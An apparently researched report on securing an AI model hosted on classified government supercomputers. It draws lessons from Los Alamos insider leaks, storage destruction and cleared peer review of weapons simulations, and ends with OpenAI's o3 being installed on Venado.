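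Sequoia had 55 petabytes of disk storage when LLNL shut it down in January 2020, according to HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020). That is enough for about 27,000 copies of a two-terabyte model. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is, and the contents remain until something overwrites them, so deletion would not make the disks safe. Flash drives are even harder to clean because they have spare areas that ordinary software cannot reach.

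When Los Alamos turned off its Roadrunner supercomputer in 2013, a spokesman told Ars Technica (2013) that a shredder would destroy most of the computing hardware because the machine had run classified calculations for years. A few items would go into storage for their historical value. Roadrunner filled 296 racks and was still the 22nd fastest supercomputer in the world.

Some retired government supercomputers are reused. A program at the New Mexico Consortium, a research organization, collected old machines for students and scientists who otherwise had no access to one. Its chief information officer told Route Fifty (2015) that it could never accept hard drives, flash memory or anything else that had stored data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, removed and shredded more than 32,000 hard drives even from an unclassified storage system, because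 the data still belonged to the users, according to the laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024).

Shredding works only if the owner knows where all the copies are. A hosted model's weights could be on the supercomputer's main disks, the transfer servers, the tapes that brought them in and any backups. A large machine may also copy files automatically to save time. El Capitan, for example, puts the files a program needs at start-up into storage close to the processors, so that thousands of nodes don't all have to read them from the same disks. A host that copied a model's weights in a similar way would have to treat every one of those nodes as having held the model.

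## Has the isolation kept weapons secrets in?

Four cases at Los Alamos led to major federal inquiries. A weapons scientist copied simulation codes onto portable tapes in the 1990s, and two hard drives disappeared for weeks in 2000. The laboratory shut down in 2004 over two apparently missing disks that turned out never to have existed, and in 2006 police found classified documents in the home of a contractor's former employee. The problems came from people with authorized access, and investigators traced none of them to an outsider breaking into a secure network.

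### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons. Over several years he moved the equivalent of 400,000 pages of weapons files from the secure part of the laboratory's computer system to an unclassified part that people could reach from outside. He then copied the files onto ten portable tapes. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh told the Senate in *Statement for the Record* (2000) that this took nearly 40 hours on 70 different days. They argued that he could not have done this by accident, because he had to override controls meant to prevent accidental transfers.

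The tapes held weapons codes, the data they rely on, and input files with the exact dimensions of American warheads. Previously, only two secure sites had held the complete set. A Los Alamos expert testified that in the wrong hands the material could "change the global strategic balance." Lee's experts argued that the material was already public, though they had not examined the tapes.

At that time, the classified and unclassified files were on different parts of the same system, and a user could override the controls between them. Lee therefore got past a weaker barrier than the air gap and two-person review that now protect El Capitan.

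The FBI took years to notice the copying because it suspected Lee of leaking warhead secrets to China and was investigating that instead. The Department of Energy had also misdescribed the suspected leak. A Justice Department review, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2001), concluded that the government had spent "years investigating the wrong crime."

The Attorney General's Review Team found that the FBI could have searched Lee's computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998. During that time, Lee kept full access to X Division's classified computers and to a vault of 50,000 documents, and in 1997 he made one of the most important tapes. The FBI had at first wanted him to keep his access to avoid making him suspicious. In August 1997 its director told the Department of Energy that the investigation should no longer affect whether Lee kept his access, but the department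 did nothing until December 1998. Investigators searched Lee's office with his consent in March 1999, and the search eventually led to his prosecution.

The review team also rejected allegations that racial bias had led investigators to Lee, who was born in Taiwan. Others in government had made that allegation, as Gehrke reported in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (2001).

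In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but none of espionage. There were so many counts because prosecutors charged him separately for each of 19 files and ten tapes, as Reno explained in *Statement of Attorney General Janet Reno*. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before the case collapsed. The lead FBI agent had to correct testimony he had given against Lee. Judge James Parker's early rulings also suggested that a trial would force the government to reveal weapons secrets in open court, so the secrecy of the files made it harder to punish someone for copying them.

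In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, for keeping a tape outside X Division's secure area. Judge Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, with no fine or probation, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000). Parker told Lee that he "deserved to be punished" for a serious crime but that his punishment had been harsh, according to The New York Times' *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000). He also apologized for the way the government had held Lee. Parker said the top decision-makers in the Justice and Energy departments "have embarrassed our entire nation," according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*.

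Reno and Freeh stood by all 59 counts. They said they had accepted the plea mainly to find out what had happened to seven missing tapes. Just before the hearing, Lee revealed that he had also made copies, so 14 or more tapes could be missing. He said he had disposed of them at the laboratory, but nobody ever found them, according to the Sun Journal. Without the tapes, investigators had no physical proof that the secrets had not reached anyone else.

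The case helped persuade Congress to create NNSA, which began work in March 2000. The energy secretary also ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified files to unclassified machines. Los Alamos had still not fully carried out that order in 2006.

### The hard drives behind the photocopier

The two drives that went missing in 2000 were each about the size of a deck of cards. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, whose members find and disable nuclear devices, and they held information that could help a hostile group design a weapon. Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee* that some of it was Sigma 14 data.

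On May 7 staff noticed that the drives were not in their vault. They were required to report this within eight hours, but the laboratory's director did not find out until June 1. Some employees argued that the drives did not count as missing until someone had checked whether another laboratory had them for an exercise. On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier in X Division, in a room that investigators had searched repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. An official told the newspaper that whoever had them had probably been afraid to come forward.

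President Clinton's administration asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to review the case. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), they wrote that they did not know whether someone had lost, misplaced or stolen the drives, which might have been gone since January. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told senators that there was no evidence of espionage (Nextgov, *DOE ignored year-old security report*, 2000). But a thief could have copied the drives and put them back, so finding them did not rule out theft.

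Richardson ordered encryption for classified information on drives and better control over who entered the vaults. Baker and Hamilton also recommended bar codes for disks and stricter protection for collections of secrets. They argued that each document on the drives was probably classified correctly, but that storing so many in one small object made its loss much more serious. This reasoning also applies to an AI model, which can combine facts that are fairly harmless on their own.

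### The disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16 the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work except activities designated critical. Most office work and other low-risk activities resumed by the middle of August, but most of the riskiest work restarted between October and February. Some hazardous activities that had continued under special oversight did not return to normal until May 2005.

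The disks had never existed. Employees had entered bar codes for disks they expected to make, then falsified the inventory to hide the mistake, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). News reports that the disks were imaginary began circulating in mid-August, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The Department of Energy reached the same conclusion in a memo the following January, as Mason reported in *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*.

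Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and NNSA put it at up to $370 million. GAO found that neither figure was accurate. Los Alamos had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown, so it used a formula based on the share of each unit's work that had stopped. NNSA counted a unit's entire labor cost until all its work had resumed.

GAO gave the example of a unit that spends $10,000 a day on labor, a tenth of it on the riskiest work. Once all the other work had restarted, Los Alamos would count $1,000 a day and NNSA would still count $10,000. The laboratory also left out some support costs, which would have raised its total to about $155 million. NNSA described its own figure as a maximum, so the true cost probably lies between $155 million and $370 million. Nobody can work it out more exactly. Los Alamos said that reconstructing employees' hours would take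 16,000 hours of work, cost $1.6 million and probably not produce a better answer.

Other Department of Energy sites had to stop using certain classified disks and drives until they had checked their own inventories. They reported spending another $13.2 million.

The shutdown delayed work on the W76, B61 and W88 weapons, though Los Alamos changed only one major delivery date for its weapons programs. Program managers said almost all the affected programs had caught up by the end of September 2005. The laboratory also canceled a training session for international nuclear inspectors, and some of them went into the field without it.

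The department cut the University of California's fee for running Los Alamos to $2.9 million, out of a possible $8.7 million. No national laboratory had ever received a larger cut, according to *NUKE LAB FEE SLASHED* (2005). The more useful change was reducing the number of classified items that could go missing. Los Alamos went from more than 80,000 classified disks, drives and similar items in late 2003 to about 20,000 by March 2005, held in 20 central libraries run by security specialists. It had moved much of the information onto secure networks and planned to keep fewer than 5,000 items once it had expanded its classified network.

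### Classified papers in a private home

On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos answered a call at the home of a former employee of a laboratory subcontractor. They found more than 200 classified documents on paper and images of classified documents on a flash drive, according to *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (2007), testimony by the Department of Energy's inspector general. The employee had been scanning classified documents to create a searchable archive for weapons researchers.

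The laboratory had not noticed that anything was missing. According to Friedman, it might never have found out if the police had not visited the house for an unrelated reason.

Friedman's office found that Los Alamos had left unneeded computer ports active, despite the order that followed the Lee case. The laboratory had bought locks for the racks that held its classified computers but decided not to use them in rooms that were vaults. It also gave the employee access to a printer they did not need for the job. One person served as both system administrator and security officer and so supervised their own work. Los Alamos officials said the same arrangement existed in other classified computing areas.

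The laboratory had more than 2,700 classified computing operations, but the federal office on site had the equivalent of one and a half employees for classified computer security, and they did not inspect the machines. Another federal office was supposed to carry out a detailed inspection every two years but had not done so for about four, partly because of the 2004 shutdown. The shutdown was meant to improve security, but it helped delay an inspection that might have found the open ports.

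In *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Friedman wrote that the employee appeared to have deliberately ignored security training, and called human failure the key component. But stronger controls could have made the theft harder. A Los Alamos manager conceded that locking the racks might have prevented the employee from copying data onto the flash drive.

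The department ordered a review of computer ports at all its sites, and the head of NNSA resigned in January 2007. His replacement told Congress that he had the job partly because the energy secretary was dissatisfied with security at Los Alamos (*Testimony on "Security at Los Alamos National Laboratory"*, D'Agostino, 2007).

Auditors kept finding security problems. In 2008 the inspector general warned that weaknesses in how the department approved classified systems could allow "similar diversions" (Government Executive, *Energy told to tighten cybersecurity policies*). GAO's *Information Security* (2009) called for further action to protect the classified network at Los Alamos. It found weaknesses in how the network identified users, limited their access, encrypted information and monitored compliance, according to Defense Daily. Los Alamos had spent $433 million on the network since 2001,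 but only about a tenth of that went to its core cybersecurity program (Lobsenz, *Despite Big Spending, Los Alamos Cyber Weaknesses Remain*).

In a later case, an anonymous complaint alleged that a Los Alamos employee was posing as a derivative classifier, one of the people who decide what may leave the laboratory. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* found no resulting leak, but warned that one could happen without better controls. A laboratory that relies on such people to review outgoing files has to check their authority as well as the files.

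### Insiders and outsiders

Two smaller incidents fit the pattern. In December 2003 Los Alamos lost track of ten classified disks and thought staff had probably destroyed them without keeping a record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. In January 2007 officials of the company that ran the laboratory apparently sent classified information over open e-mail networks, according to eWEEK's *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data*.

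All six cases began with people who had authorized access, and none began with a known break-in from outside. Five concerned portable media, though the media in the 2004 case never existed. In four cases, the laboratory lost control of secrets: Lee's tapes, the hard drives, the papers and flash drive, and the e-mails.

Isolation may explain this pattern, because if outsiders cannot reach a secure network, the remaining threats are the people inside and the objects they can carry. Investigators would also see the same pattern if they were better at catching insiders, and six incidents at one laboratory are not a fair sample of all losses. An inventory can reveal a missing disk but not a copied file, because the original is still there. The FBI found Lee's copying during an investigation of something else, and the police found the 2006 documents by chance. A skilled foreign intruder would try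 to leave less evidence than either. The government might also keep a successful intrusion secret, to protect its sources or to avoid telling the intruder what it knew.

These cases therefore cannot show how often secrets leak, or that outsiders have never succeeded. But they show that an air gap is not enough to stop someone who already has access. Anyone hosting a hazardous AI model would have to plan for a trusted employee copying it.

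### Did the crackdowns help?

There was a good case for being strict. Government reviewers had examined about 115 reports on security at the department and its laboratories from 1979 to 1999 and repeatedly found the same serious problems. Warren Rudman, the former senator who led that review, told Nextgov that the department should have the sort of security found at "a remote U.S. Army post in Timbuktu." A 2001 report to managers at Los Alamos found that employees saw excessive safety and security rules as an obstacle to science. Even the 2004 shutdown uncovered 430 safety and security problems that the laboratory had to fix before resuming work.

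After the 2006 case, members of Congress threatened to take classified work away from Los Alamos or close the lab. Representative Joe Barton complained of "an absolute inability and unwillingness" to deal with routine security, as quoted in Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *Congress Investigates LANL Security Breaches*.

Baker and Hamilton agreed that even one major loss could do irreversible damage. But they found that the Lee case, the search for the hard drives and a recent fire had devastated morale and productivity. Some scientists had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. Rules changed so often, and with so little consultation, that some employees could not run programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. One employee described the policy as "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ." Another employee estimated that the laboratory had lost half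 its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment.

Fear also made security worse. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the Department of Energy's Albuquerque office had encouraged staff to report more violations, and that officials "started coming after us" when the numbers rose. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy, because people who expected prosecution would hide their mistakes. Four years later, employees falsified records to hide that two disks did not exist. Their motives are not public, but a union official at the laboratory said people did not report missing items because they feared the consequences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*.

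The 2006 case supports strict controls more than harsh punishment. By then Los Alamos had been through a criminal prosecution, a long shutdown and a record fee cut, but still had not disabled the ports that the energy secretary had told it to control seven years earlier. Disabling them would have made copying harder without giving anyone a reason to hide an honest mistake.

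## How are simulations checked when outsiders may not see them?

Weapons designers cannot publish warhead simulations for other scientists to check, so the laboratories rely on reviewers with clearances. The people who wrote the code test it first, then designers at a rival laboratory examine the results, and every few years a panel of outside scientists reviews the methods. Everyone else usually sees a short unclassified summary, if NNSA releases one.

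### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly. Programmers run the code on a simple problem with a known exact answer, such as a blast spreading from a single point through uniform gas. They then repeat the run with smaller grid cells and see how fast the error shrinks. With many common methods, halving the width of the cells should cut the error to about a quarter. If it doesn't, the code probably has a bug.

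No exact answer exists for a whole warhead, so the best available test is to rerun the simulation with the warhead divided into smaller and smaller cells until the result stops changing. This soon takes too much computing time, because the largest calculations would already run for weeks or months on an exascale machine, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). Designers therefore often have to accept a result without knowing exactly how much the cell size affected it.

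Validation means checking that the equations describe the real object. *ASC Business Plan 2015* (Wade, 2015) describes how the laboratories compare codes with experiments and old nuclear tests, often starting with programs that cover a single kind of physics, then the full weapons codes. Verification and validation received about $53 million in fiscal year 2015, or 9 percent of ASC's budget.

The laboratories can still validate anything that does not involve a nuclear explosion. Engineers had to design the B61-12 bomb to fit the F-35 fighter before they had an F-35 to test it on, so they relied on simulations. The Department of Energy says later flight tests showed that the simulations were accurate. This is good evidence for the engineering codes, because the predictions came before the measurements.

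The laboratories can check simulations of the nuclear explosion itself only against old test records, which have gaps and include some results that nobody has fully explained. Designers also seldom tested weapons close to the point of failure, where an aging warhead might end up.

In 2006 Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine how the laboratories were handling these problems. The resulting study, which includes *Use of the QMU Methodology*, found that the codes had four adjustable "knobs". Each knob stood in for physics that the laboratories did not understand in detail, and designers set it so that the simulation matched important features of old tests. The committee said the four knobs together represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion, and described them further only in a classified annex.

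A code can match an old test for the wrong reason. Suppose the grid cells are too large, which makes a simulated explosion 5 percent too weak. A designer who does not know the cause could adjust another parameter until the result matches the test. The two errors would cancel and the code would look accurate, but they might not cancel for a warhead with older plutonium. The committee found that the laboratories did not estimate errors from cell size in practice, so the laboratories could not separate those errors from errors in the physics.

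### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have used quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to judge a warhead from these comparisons. Designers identify "gates", the conditions a weapon must meet at each stage of an explosion. For example, the first stage, called the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second. For each gate they estimate the minimum value needed, the value the weapon will reach, and how wrong these estimates could be.

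The margin, M, is the distance between the expected value and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, combines possible errors in both. Suppose a gate has a threshold of 10 in arbitrary units, the best estimate of the weapon's performance is 14, and the total uncertainty is 2. The margin is then 4 and the ratio M/U is 2. If the ratio were 1, a plausible combination of errors would use up the whole margin. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because their estimate of U may be too low.

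The National Academies gave the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15, a ratio of 3.3. Engineers can measure all these numbers by testing many detonators. For gates inside a nuclear explosion, most of the numbers have to come from the codes, old tests and expert judgment.

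The committee called QMU "sound and valuable" but criticized how the laboratories used it. The laboratories had not agreed whether U should mean one standard deviation or two. In the example with a margin of 4 and an uncertainty of 2, suppose possible errors in the margin follow a bell curve. If U is one standard deviation, the weapon has about a 2 percent chance of missing the threshold. If U is two, the chance is about 3 in 100,000, even though the M/U ratio is the same. The real distribution may not be a bell curve, in which case neither figure would be right.

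A single ratio can also hide whether the uncertainty comes from differences between weapons or from doubt about their design. The committee imagined one type of warhead in which loose manufacturing makes 10 percent of the weapons fail, and another in which all the weapons are identical but scientists are only 90 percent sure that the design works. Using two weapons against a target would raise the chance of at least one success to 99 percent in the first case, but it would stay at 90 percent in the second, because either both would work or both would fail.

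The National Academies found that the laboratories' list of gates was incomplete and that they had not fully applied the method to some of the gates on it. They also found too little documentation for the method to be consistent or transparent. Raymond Orbach, then the Department of Energy's undersecretary for science, had suggested calculating full probability distributions instead of relying on M and U. The committee thought the idea was worth exploring, but the examples it saw treated every input value in a chosen range as equally likely, so the shape of the resulting distribution meant little.

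The committee concluded that QMU would depend on expert judgment for the foreseeable future. Nobody had a reliable formula for deciding whether a new problem was similar enough to past tests for the code to be trustworthy. This seriously limits outside review, because a designer's judgment may be much harder to check than a calculation.

### Review by the rival laboratory

Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of weapons, and each writes its own codes. This costs more than sharing one code, but Wade defended it as a way to avoid relying on a single approach, since each laboratory can choose its own physics models and numerical techniques. He wrote that the laboratories support each other through "withering analysis of each other's work".

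If two independently written codes give the same answer, that answer is unlikely to come from a programming mistake in one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the physics is right, because both laboratories learned from the same nuclear tests and could share a wrong assumption that each considers obvious.

The laboratories also compete for work. In 2007 each entered a design for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed weapon that NNSA hoped to certify without a nuclear test, and NNSA chose Livermore's. Competition gives reviewers a good reason to look for faults, but also an interest in finding some. Both laboratories depend on NNSA for money, so neither has much to gain from showing that the whole approach is unreliable.

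Differences between the laboratories sometimes made review harder. The National Academies recommended that the laboratories agree on definitions and a common list of gates, but keep trying different ways of estimating uncertainty. Reviewers need to know what the other laboratory means by a number, even if they would have calculated it differently.

### The annual assessment

President Clinton ordered a yearly review of the stockpile in 1995, and Congress made it law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must each report whether the warheads are safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing to be sure.

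The law also requires each director to set up "red teams" of experts to challenge the assessment. A red team must include people from both of the other weapons laboratories, and it gives its findings to the director. The secretaries of energy and defense can add comments to the directors' reports but must send the reports to the President unchanged, which makes it harder for an official in Washington to soften a warning. The reports then go to Congress in classified form.

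A director who signs such a letter takes personal responsibility for its conclusion, which is a useful incentive to get it right. However, a director who called for a nuclear test would be admitting that the laboratory's substitute for testing was not good enough. The red team has less at stake, but it reports to the director rather than to Congress.

The National Academies found that quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) still played only a limited part in the yearly warhead assessments. They recommended that the laboratories report the margin (M) and uncertainty (U) for every gate critical to a warhead's performance. The Department of Energy later called simulation results a cornerstone of the yearly reports, but readers without a clearance cannot see whether those reports now include all the M/U ratios.

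### Outsiders with clearances

In 2004, NNSA requested a study of QMU from the JASON advisory group, which reviewed the method before the National Academies did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties*, the main report became public after a Freedom of Information Act request. A short appendix on how the method applied to weapons was classified.

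The National Academies committee had access to material up to Secret Restricted Data. It visited all three laboratories in August and September 2007, where it heard detailed presentations and held round-table discussions with designers. It had to write its report in secure facilities, and NNSA's classification officials then reviewed the text. The agency under review therefore decided what the public could read, though the published report still contains criticisms.

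The pool of people who can serve on panels like these is limited, because members must understand the physics, hold the right clearance and not work for the program. Some members of the National Academies committee briefed their colleagues on the earlier JASON study of the same method. That was efficient, but a committee whose members know an earlier review is less likely to bring an entirely fresh view.

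### How long does plutonium last?

The best public example of cleared review concerns pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Explosives compress the pit to start the nuclear reaction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explained that about one plutonium atom in 30,000 decays each year, and the fragments knock nearby atoms out of place. If this damage weakened the warhead's first stage too much, the second stage would fail completely. How long pits last also affected a large spending decision, because short-lived pits would require a factory to replace them.

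Los Alamos and Livermore had to estimate pit lifetimes by September 2006, and Congress required a JASON review. JASON had been examining the work since July 2004 and had already sent the laboratories recommendations, which they largely followed. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) is the unclassified version of JASON's final report.

The laboratories had three kinds of evidence. They reexamined old nuclear tests that had used pits of different ages. They measured naturally aged plutonium and samples they had aged faster by adding plutonium-238, a form that decays much more quickly. They also simulated how a primary would perform as the properties of its plutonium changed.

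They then used QMU to estimate pit lifetimes from the results. A pit reaches the end of its life when its margin falls to the level of the uncertainty. If aging reduces the margin at a steady, well-known rate and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is the starting margin minus the uncertainty, divided by that rate. With a starting margin of 4, an uncertainty of 2 and a loss of 0.01 a year, the pit would last 200 years.

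This method works badly for weapons that start with little margin. If the margin were only 2.2, the same pit would last 20 years, and raising the estimated uncertainty from 2 to 2.1 would cut that to 10. With the original margin, the same change would shorten the pit's lifetime only from 200 years to 190. JASON made a similar point about low-margin weapons and concluded that the main problem for some was how little margin they had when new.

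JASON judged the laboratories' framework scientifically valid. It found that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years with respect to plutonium aging, and that the laboratories had proposed or begun fixes for the rest. The outside panel was more confident than the laboratories, which had estimated a minimum of 85 years for most pits, according to NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006).

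JASON also identified weak points. Aged plutonium was stronger in slow laboratory tests at ordinary temperatures and pressures, but nobody knew how relevant this was to plutonium in an exploding weapon. JASON's most urgent recommendation was that the estimates for several weapons receive more peer review within a few weeks. The laboratories had largely finished that review by the time the public version of the report appeared.

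The finding weakened one argument for new pits, but its effect on policy is hard to isolate. The Federation of American Scientists predicted that it would probably not change the government's plans, arguing that the real purpose of the Reliable Replacement Warhead was to keep weapons factories operating. Congress refused to fund that warhead for fiscal year 2008, but the reason it gave was the need for a new nuclear strategy first, not the lifespan of existing pits. By 2018 NNSA was planning to make 80 pits a year, and in 2019 Congress required that capacity by law.

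### The follow-up

The Senate asked for another JASON study in 2018. The request was too broad for one summer, so JASON wrote a short letter in November 2019, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. JASON reported that experiments had now detected changes in aging plutonium but that current assessments showed no impending problem. But it warned that the codes might be unreliable for pits much older than those the laboratories had experience with. It also said the laboratories had not given studies of aging enough priority over the previous decade.

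JASON urged the country to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible", partly because building a factory would take so long that some pits would reach about 80 years old even under the best conditions. The public letter gave no new estimate of pit lifetimes, and JASON put its detailed findings in a secret appendix. NNSA accepted the findings and later used the letter to help justify its production plans. An uncleared reader could not tell whether JASON had become less confident in the 100-year figure or was only being cautious.

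NNSA adopted a ten-year research plan on plutonium aging in 2021, which GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2024) examined. Congress then ordered a full review of the science, which JASON finished in March 2026. JASON's unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), said the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today. It recommended rigorous outside review of some statistical analyses, especially those using old data from experiments designed for other purposes.

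NNSA first released the summary with every finding blacked out, citing an exemption that protects the government's internal deliberations, not classified information. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, the Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether the agency was suppressing evidence against its own program. NNSA released the summary's text in August but still withheld the full report, according to Liang (2026) in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*.

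Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argued in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA was cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. The summary supports them on the present condition of the pits. But it also recommends building the capacity to make new ones in case aging causes problems later, so both sides can quote it. The full report might settle how soon aging could cause problems, but outsiders cannot read it.

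### What scientists without clearances can check

The laboratories publish a good deal of the science behind the codes. JASON's public report on pits, for example, explains why plutonium should not swell the way some metals do in a nuclear reactor. A materials scientist can examine that argument without knowing the shape of a pit. Decay is also easy to check, because physicists know the rates precisely. JASON calculated that if changes in composition were the only effect of aging, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years.

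The laboratories also release "proxies", small programs that imitate how a weapons code uses a computer. Livermore's LULESH, for example, divides material into cells and moves data between processors much as a large code would, but it can solve only a simple point-blast problem. Chip designers and university researchers use proxies to find out what would make a weapons code run faster. They cannot use them to check the code's predictions about a warhead, because the proxies do not model one.

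Outsiders can see more of the method in the open university simulations that ASC funds, now under the Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program. The researchers validate these simulations against experiments and can publish their results, including the failures, and other groups can try the same techniques. According to Wade, the program also gives students relevant experience and may lead some to jobs at the weapons laboratories. This helps with the shortage of reviewers, although students who take those jobs are no longer outsiders.

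The National Academies reviewed the computing program again in 2023, at Congress's request. They praised its simulations as impressive and state of the art, but concluded that "business-as-usual" would not be enough for the next 20 years. Their committee received classified briefings but decided that a classified annex would not change its findings. Outsiders can apparently say a lot about the program's quality without publishing secrets, at least when they are assessing computers and staffing rather than a particular warhead.

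Several of the problems the committee found involved the laboratories' separation from the rest of computing. The laboratories' programming tools had drifted away from those used in industry and universities, which made it harder to recruit staff and maintain software. Popular scientific tools such as Python had come mainly from elsewhere, and the laboratories were not traditionally strong in machine learning. The committee also expected classification to hinder the large-scale data sharing that AI needs. Secrecy only partly explains the separation, since the laboratories also choose languages such as C++ for speed.

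The National Academies wanted NNSA to write a new computing plan and have a panel of distinguished experts review it within a year. They also recommended attracting more foreign scientists while managing the security risks, but did not propose opening the weapons codes.

### Can cleared review replace public review?

Cleared review has the advantage of giving competent rivals almost complete access. A journal referee usually reads the paper and perhaps some data, and seldom reruns a large simulation. A designer from the other laboratory can study the input files, compare the result with that of a separate code and question the person who did the work. The National Academies committee found specific faults, such as the missing estimates of numerical error, that no outsider could have found in a published summary.

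Critics can reply that the reviewers come from a small group with shared interests. NNSA pays for the laboratories and has commissioned JASON's studies. The 2023 National Academies report has an appendix disclosing "unavoidable conflicts of interest". The group is also losing some of its most useful members, the designers with direct experience of a full nuclear test. In 2015, Wade expected the laboratories to have none left within about five years.

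Public replication would bring in people with different training and no stake in the program, who might find more bugs and challenge more assumptions. It could not fully resolve the hardest question, because nobody is carrying out new nuclear tests, and thousands of additional physicists would still be comparing the codes with the same old data. Publishing the codes would also help foreign weapons designers, which is a very serious drawback.

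The plutonium reviews suggest that cleared experts can review technical evidence well. JASON examined the evidence over several years, disagreed with the laboratories on the figure and said where the evidence was weak. Nothing in the 2026 summary suggests that JASON's reassurance about the near term was wrong. But the reviews were less successful at getting the agency to act. Thirteen years after the first study, JASON found that research on aging had not received enough priority, and in 2026 the agency tried to keep even an unclassified summary from the public.

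Review by people with clearances can therefore reasonably replace public review of a calculation, but it is a poor substitute for public pressure on the people who commission it. Congress can supply some of that pressure, as it did when it ordered the plutonium studies, but only if someone tells its members what to ask for.

The host of a scientific AI model would have an advantage over the weapons laboratories because outsiders could check some of the model's answers without seeing the model. If it predicted that a compound would kill a bacterium, for example, an ordinary laboratory could often test the prediction. That would work only for answers that were safe to release, so reviewers with clearances would still have to check the most dangerous ones.

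## What happened when an OpenAI model was installed on a classified supercomputer?

In 2025 Los Alamos installed OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer it was moving to classified use. The laboratory wanted help with secret work and was not trying to contain o3, which anyone could already pay to use. This is still probably the best public example of a weapons laboratory taking custody of a leading company's model.

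### From agreement to delivery

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on January 30, 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model", a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI and Los Alamos had already worked together to study whether AI could help someone create a biological weapon. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described the announcement as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the new Trump administration, whose representatives attended the event in Washington.

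OpenAI normally keeps its model weights private, and customers send their questions over the internet. A weapons designer cannot send Restricted Data that way, so OpenAI had to provide a copy of the weights.

OpenAI said the partnership would include "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would carry out the review or whether it could refuse a use. When OpenAI runs a model itself, it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once Los Alamos had a working copy on a closed network, OpenAI needed the laboratory's help to do either.

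The fullest account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting Los Alamos in January 2026. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. Even a two-terabyte model fits on one portable drive, so the weights were about as easy to lose as the drives that disappeared at Los Alamos in 2000.

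### When did Venado become a classified machine?

Sources differ on what happened. Vox reported that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, and that Los Alamos moved it to a secure network in August for weapons work.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's own statements suggest an earlier date. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), dated May 15, described the machine as moving to a classified network. In it, Mark Chadwick, who oversees the laboratory's simulation and computing, said the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving to the classified network "earlier this year".

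Both accounts could be partly right, because moving a supercomputer to a classified network can take months, as it did with El Capitan. Venado could have left the open network in May and become available for weapons research in August. If Vox has the order right, though, o3 may have spent up to three months on an open machine. That hardly mattered because o3 was already on sale, but with a hazardous model it would matter a great deal whether the computer was still on an open network when the briefcases arrived.

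### The machine and its users

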